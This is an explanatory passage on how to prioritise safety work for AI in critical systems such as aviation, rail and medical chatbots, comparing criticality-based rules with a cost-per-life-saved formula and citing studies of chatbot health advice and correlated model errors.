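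People exposed to critical systems often can't opt out. A shopper can ignore recommendations, but a pedestrian has to share the street with driverless cars, and an unconscious patient can't decline a sepsis alert. Since these people never agreed to the risk, developers and regulators have a stronger duty to protect them. The argument is weaker for airline passengers, who choose to fly, although they can't check the software.

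Bloomfield and Rushby write that systems that could do serious harm also require orders of magnitude more confidence than everyday systems. A light review against general principles may be enough for a home fridge, but a flight function may need a failure rate below one in a billion per hour and strong grounds for believing that figure, which is far too low to judge from experience.

They think it is "not sufficient to just try harder" with everyday methods, because critical systems need different ones. These methods take years to develop. Aviation's standards committee, for example, has still not agreed on guidance for machine learning at the top two assurance levels. This supports starting early, even on critical uses that nobody plans to deploy soon.

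*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) gives a more formal reason for treating critical uses differently. It defines safety as reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of outcomes bad enough to count as harm. Risk is the expected harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the probabilities, for example because the training data contain no icy roads. Ordinary training minimises average error on the available examples, which reduces risk but does little about epistemic uncertainty.

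Average accuracy is enough for a spam filter because its developer can train it on billions of examples and test it on millions of users, and a lost email rarely injures anyone. A surgical robot meets far more situations than its training data cover, and one mistake can injure a patient. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) distinguishes consequential uses such as medical diagnosis (Type A), which need special safety strategies, from large-scale uses with minor consequences (Type B), which do not.

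The same approach can set priorities within one system. Varshney and Alemzadeh describe using 14 years of incident reports to the FDA to learn how surgical robots harm patients, so that developers can focus on those situations. But their two groups are based on the assumption that large scale and severe consequences rarely go together, and a chatbot that gives medical advice to millions of people has both.

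### A formula for the value of a safety measure

A simple formula can compare safety measures for different systems:

value = uses × probability of failure × harm per failure × share of failures prevented ÷ cost

Criticality affects the calculation only through the harm per failure. British railway staff do a similar calculation, but they divide the cost by the number of incidents averted. *Cost of safety impact*, guidance from the rail industry's safety body, RSSB, gives the example of spending £100,000 to avert ten incidents, which is £10,000 per incident.

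In the following invented case, a government has to choose between improving a flight function and a health chatbot. All figures are per year except those for a single use or failure.

| | Flight function | Health chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million flight hours | 100 million consultations |
| Probability of a fatal failure | 1 in 10 million per hour | 1 in a million per consultation |
| Deaths per failure | 100 | 1 |
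| Expected deaths | 10 | 100 |
| Share of failures prevented | Half | A fifth |
| Lives saved | 5 | 20 |
| Cost | $50 million | $5 million |
| Cost per life saved | $10 million | $250,000 |

The flight function is more critical on any of the transport scales, since one failure kills 100 people. But each dollar spent on the chatbot saves 40 times as many lives, because the chatbot fails more often, people use it far more, and improving it costs a tenth as much. A funder who could afford only one measure and chose by criticality alone would save 5 people instead of 20.

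If the government can afford both measures, it should probably take both. Even the flight measure, at $10 million per life saved, costs less than the $13 million or more that the US Department of Transportation considers preventing a death to be worth. The order matters when money or specialists run short, and when the same organisation can choose between the two. An aircraft manufacturer usually doesn't have that choice, because it can't spend its certification budget on another company's chatbot.

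#### What the formula leaves out

The formula sets no minimum standard. The invented flight function fails 100 times as often as the FAA allows for a catastrophic failure condition, so the manufacturer would have to fix it however good the alternatives were. Britain's safety regulator combines the two approaches. It rejects risks above a certain level in all but exceptional circumstances. Below that level, it expects companies to keep reducing risk until a further measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. Criticality is a good basis for setting the minimum, and the formula is a better guide to spending beyond it.

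The formula also depends on failure rates that may be unknown. Suppose the flight function is new, and engineers think there is a one in ten chance that it fails 100 times as often as they estimate. The expected failure rate is then about 11 times as high, and the cost per life saved falls from $10 million to about $900,000. The chatbot still ranks first, but by a factor of less than four instead of 40. Engineers would eventually correct the estimate after crashes, as they did for the 737 MAX. The chatbot's figures are uncertain too, because its developer rarely learns what happened to the user.

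The formula also counts a death the same whether it happens alone or with 99 others. British rail assessors did not always do so. According to Hansard (2002), the official record of the British Parliament, the industry used a value of £3.46 million per death prevented for accidents that kill several people or risks close to intolerable. If the government counted each death in a crash as three, the chatbot's advantage would fall from 40 times to about 13 times.

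### Small harms to very many people

Bloomfield and Rushby themselves warn that "minor risks may become intolerable when replicated on a vast scale". They want companies and governments to study representative uses of AI as well as the worst cases. Ranking systems by the harm of a single failure could put a very widely used system near the bottom, even if its failures together did more damage than a crash.

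A small percentage of ChatGPT's users can be a large number of people. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations that explicitly indicate possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. OpenAI reports that new safeguards and an updated model cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by about 65%. That figure refers to replies that departed from the company's own guidelines, not to deaths or injuries, and the clinicians who rated replies agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

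However, a bad reply to a suicidal person can do serious harm, which makes that conversation a critical use of an ordinary product. A ranking of uses by their consequences would put it near the top, so the example counts only against ranking whole products.

Harms that really are small are harder to rank. Suppose a scheduling fault wastes ten minutes for each of 100 million people, or about 1,900 years in total. Ranking faults by total time lost would put this one ahead of a fault that kills 40 people who each had 40 years left to live, a loss of 1,600 years. Many people would reject that order, and putting severe harm first avoids it. Bloomfield and Rushby treat such comparisons as value judgements, so someone must decide how much distress or inconvenience equals a death before the formula can be used to make them.

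### One general model beneath many uses

Developers increasingly build products for many industries on the same few foundation models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a fault in one of these models can spread to every application that depends on it, including those in healthcare. This seems to be a reason to fix the general model first, since one correction could help thousands of products. OpenAI's changes to ChatGPT's default model, for instance, reached users without their having to do anything.

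A component can also be more critical than its description suggests. Shaw (2026) points out in *Correctness, confidence, and context* that the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 was a configuration file, not program code, and that developers validate data less often than code. An engineer who rated the file without considering the services that relied on it would have rated it too low.

Buying models from different companies gives limited protection, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across companies. *Why Better Models Can Create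 Riskier Systems* (2026), which studies AI agents in financial markets, reports the same pattern. Neither work tested vehicles or clinical tools, but a hospital that uses one language model to check another should not assume their mistakes are independent.

Still, improving the general model can't replace work on each critical use. If each update removed 80% of harmful errors, a developer would need five updates to get from one harmful error per 1,000 uses to one per million. Guards, backups and limits on where the system operates can reduce the harm from the errors that remain, but engineers have to design these for a particular use.

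*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further and suggests that many safety-critical applications should avoid general-purpose AI altogether and use simpler models that engineers can analyse. A developer who follows this advice gains little from improvements to the general model. For everyone else, improving general models and protecting critical systems are complementary, because the many ordinary uses benefit most from better general models, while critical uses need further protection of their own.

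### Systems that are already well guarded

Further work on a critical system may achieve little if engineers have already made it very safe. If the invented flight function met the FAA's limit of one failure in a billion hours, it would kill one person every ten years on average. Halving that risk for $50 million a year would cost $1 billion per life saved.

Britain faced this problem in the 1990s with Automatic Train Protection (ATP), a conventional computer system that stops trains from passing red signals or going too fast. According to Hansard (1995), the accidents it would prevent accounted for about 3% of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides. British Rail estimated the net cost across the network at £759 million over 20 years. Hansard (1996) records official advice that other safety investments would probably save more lives and give better value. *The economics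 of automatic train protection in Britain* (Evans, 1996) agreed that ATP would save lives but found that its costs far outweighed its benefits.

In 1999 Railtrack, which then owned the tracks, chose a simpler system than Automatic Train Protection (ATP). It expected this system to prevent about 65% of the accidents caused by passing red signals, at about 20% of ATP's cost. On those figures, if ATP would have prevented nearly all such accidents, preventing each additional percentage point with ATP would have cost about seven times as much as with the simpler system. The railway still spent money on a critical function, but chose a cheaper measure.

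*AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports a survey of more than 20 experts on protecting AI from attack. It ranks possible priorities by importance and by cost-effectiveness, which takes into account the effort required and the diminishing returns from adding to work others are already doing. A funder of AI safety in transport or medicine could rank its options in the same two ways.

Estimates of the benefit can be badly wrong when accidents are rare. Resor, Smith and Patel report a finding that the accidents avoided would not alone justify positive train control, a US system similar to ATP. The NTSB thought that one federal estimate of the safety savings, $34.5 million a year, was "vastly understated", because a single serious passenger accident would probably cost more. GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013) explains that Congress made the system compulsory on many major routes after a 2008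 collision that killed 25 people. Congress's decision shows that elected officials may refuse to go on accepting a risk that analysts considered too expensive to remove. One collision doesn't prove the earlier calculation wrong, however, because the calculation already allowed for occasional disasters.

A better reply for AI is that aviation and railway signalling owe their safety records to decades of work on conventional technology, and those records do not carry over to a neural network that replaces part of such a system. Assuring the new component could therefore improve safety a lot, even though improving the old one added little.

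### Delay that costs lives

Demanding more evidence for critical uses can keep a helpful system from people who need it. The RAND modelling that Waymo cites supports this concern for driverless cars, and EASA has proposed a credit for a net safety benefit to address it.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measured how often AI systems' medical advice could cause severe harm. It used 100 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for written advice. Experts rated the possible actions in each case, and the researchers compared the AI systems' advice with those ratings. Depending on the system, following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a necessary test.

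Even the worst of these systems was therefore safer than doing nothing. But few patients would go without care, because a generalist doctor would usually treat them while they waited for a specialist. The researchers also ran a randomised study with 101 generalists, who gave better answers with AI than with conventional resources. This comparison is more realistic, but it still measured written plans rather than patient outcomes.

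The results also support testing. The worst system's rate of potentially severe harm was more than eight times the best system's, and a hospital could not have discovered this difference without a study like this one. Delay is a reason to make assurance faster and to withhold a system only when its likely harm exceeds the harm of waiting, but not to postpone the safety work. Patients wait less if researchers develop the tests before companies have products ready.

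### Rules that reward a low rating

Stricter requirements for critical systems give companies a stronger commercial reason to prefer a lower class. Suppose full assurance costs $20 million and assurance for the class below costs $2 million, so a false rating saves $18 million. If the regulator detects one false rating in ten, the penalty has to exceed $180 million to make cheating unprofitable. If it detects half of them, the penalty has to exceed only $36 million. Strict requirements therefore work only if somebody independent checks the ratings.

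A product can also escape the strict rules without being falsely rated. ECRI's *Misuse of AI chatbots tops annual list of health technology hazards* ranks chatbots first for 2026, ahead of a sudden loss of access to electronic systems. The ranking is based on expert judgement, not a count of injuries. ECRI, a patient-safety organisation, notes that these chatbots are not regulated as medical devices, although more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT for health information. The Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI’s list of health technology hazards for 2026* reports an ECRI officer's remark that the year's top hazard "isn't even a medical device".

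ECRI tested general chatbots, not those designed for health. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes a test of a health chatbot, ChatGPT Health, on 60 scenarios, each in 16 versions. The tool recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke. But AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that it underestimated the urgency of 52% of true emergencies and overestimated the urgency of 65% of non-urgent cases. The researchers tested it only once, early in 2026, and later versions of the tool may do better.

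This evidence shows that very critical advice can fall outside the strictest rules, but not that any company described its product misleadingly to avoid them. Relaxing the rules for regulated devices wouldn't help people who use unregulated ones. Regulators could instead classify products by how people actually use them, and reduce the difference in requirements between classes so that a company gains less from a low rating.

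### The order of safety work and the order of deployment

Putting safety work on the most critical systems first is compatible with the FAA's incremental approach, which starts with low-criticality functions. The FAA's approach concerns the order in which systems enter service, so researchers and engineers can focus on the most critical systems even while less critical ones are deployed first.

| | Safety work | Deployment |
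|---|---|---|
| What comes first | Uses in which a failure could kill | Uses in which a failure does little harm |
| Main reason | The methods take longest to develop, and the harm is irreversible | Developers can find faults without endangering people |
| Example | Finding ways to show that a pedestrian detector is reliable | Putting a cruise-level adviser into service |

A company could spend most of its safety budget on automatic braking while selling only a system that warns the driver. People who confuse the order of safety work with the order of deployment may rush AI into critical uses because those are the priority, or put off research on critical uses because nobody will deploy AI there for years.

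The second mistake can cause a long delay. Suppose a company needs three years of experience with low-stakes products, and its researchers need eight years to develop assurance methods for a critical one. If the research starts only after the three years, the critical product won't be ready for 11 years. If both start together, it can be ready in eight. Experience with the low-stakes product won't shorten the research much, because everyday methods don't scale up to critical systems.

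Starting early also matters because products drift towards critical uses. Shaw warns that successful products tend to accumulate new responsibilities, and argues that the confidence required should rise as the consequences become more serious and people have less chance to intervene. General chatbots have gone from drafting emails to advising people about chest pain. To keep safety work ahead of deployment, a developer has to rate how critical each new responsibility is before users depend on it.
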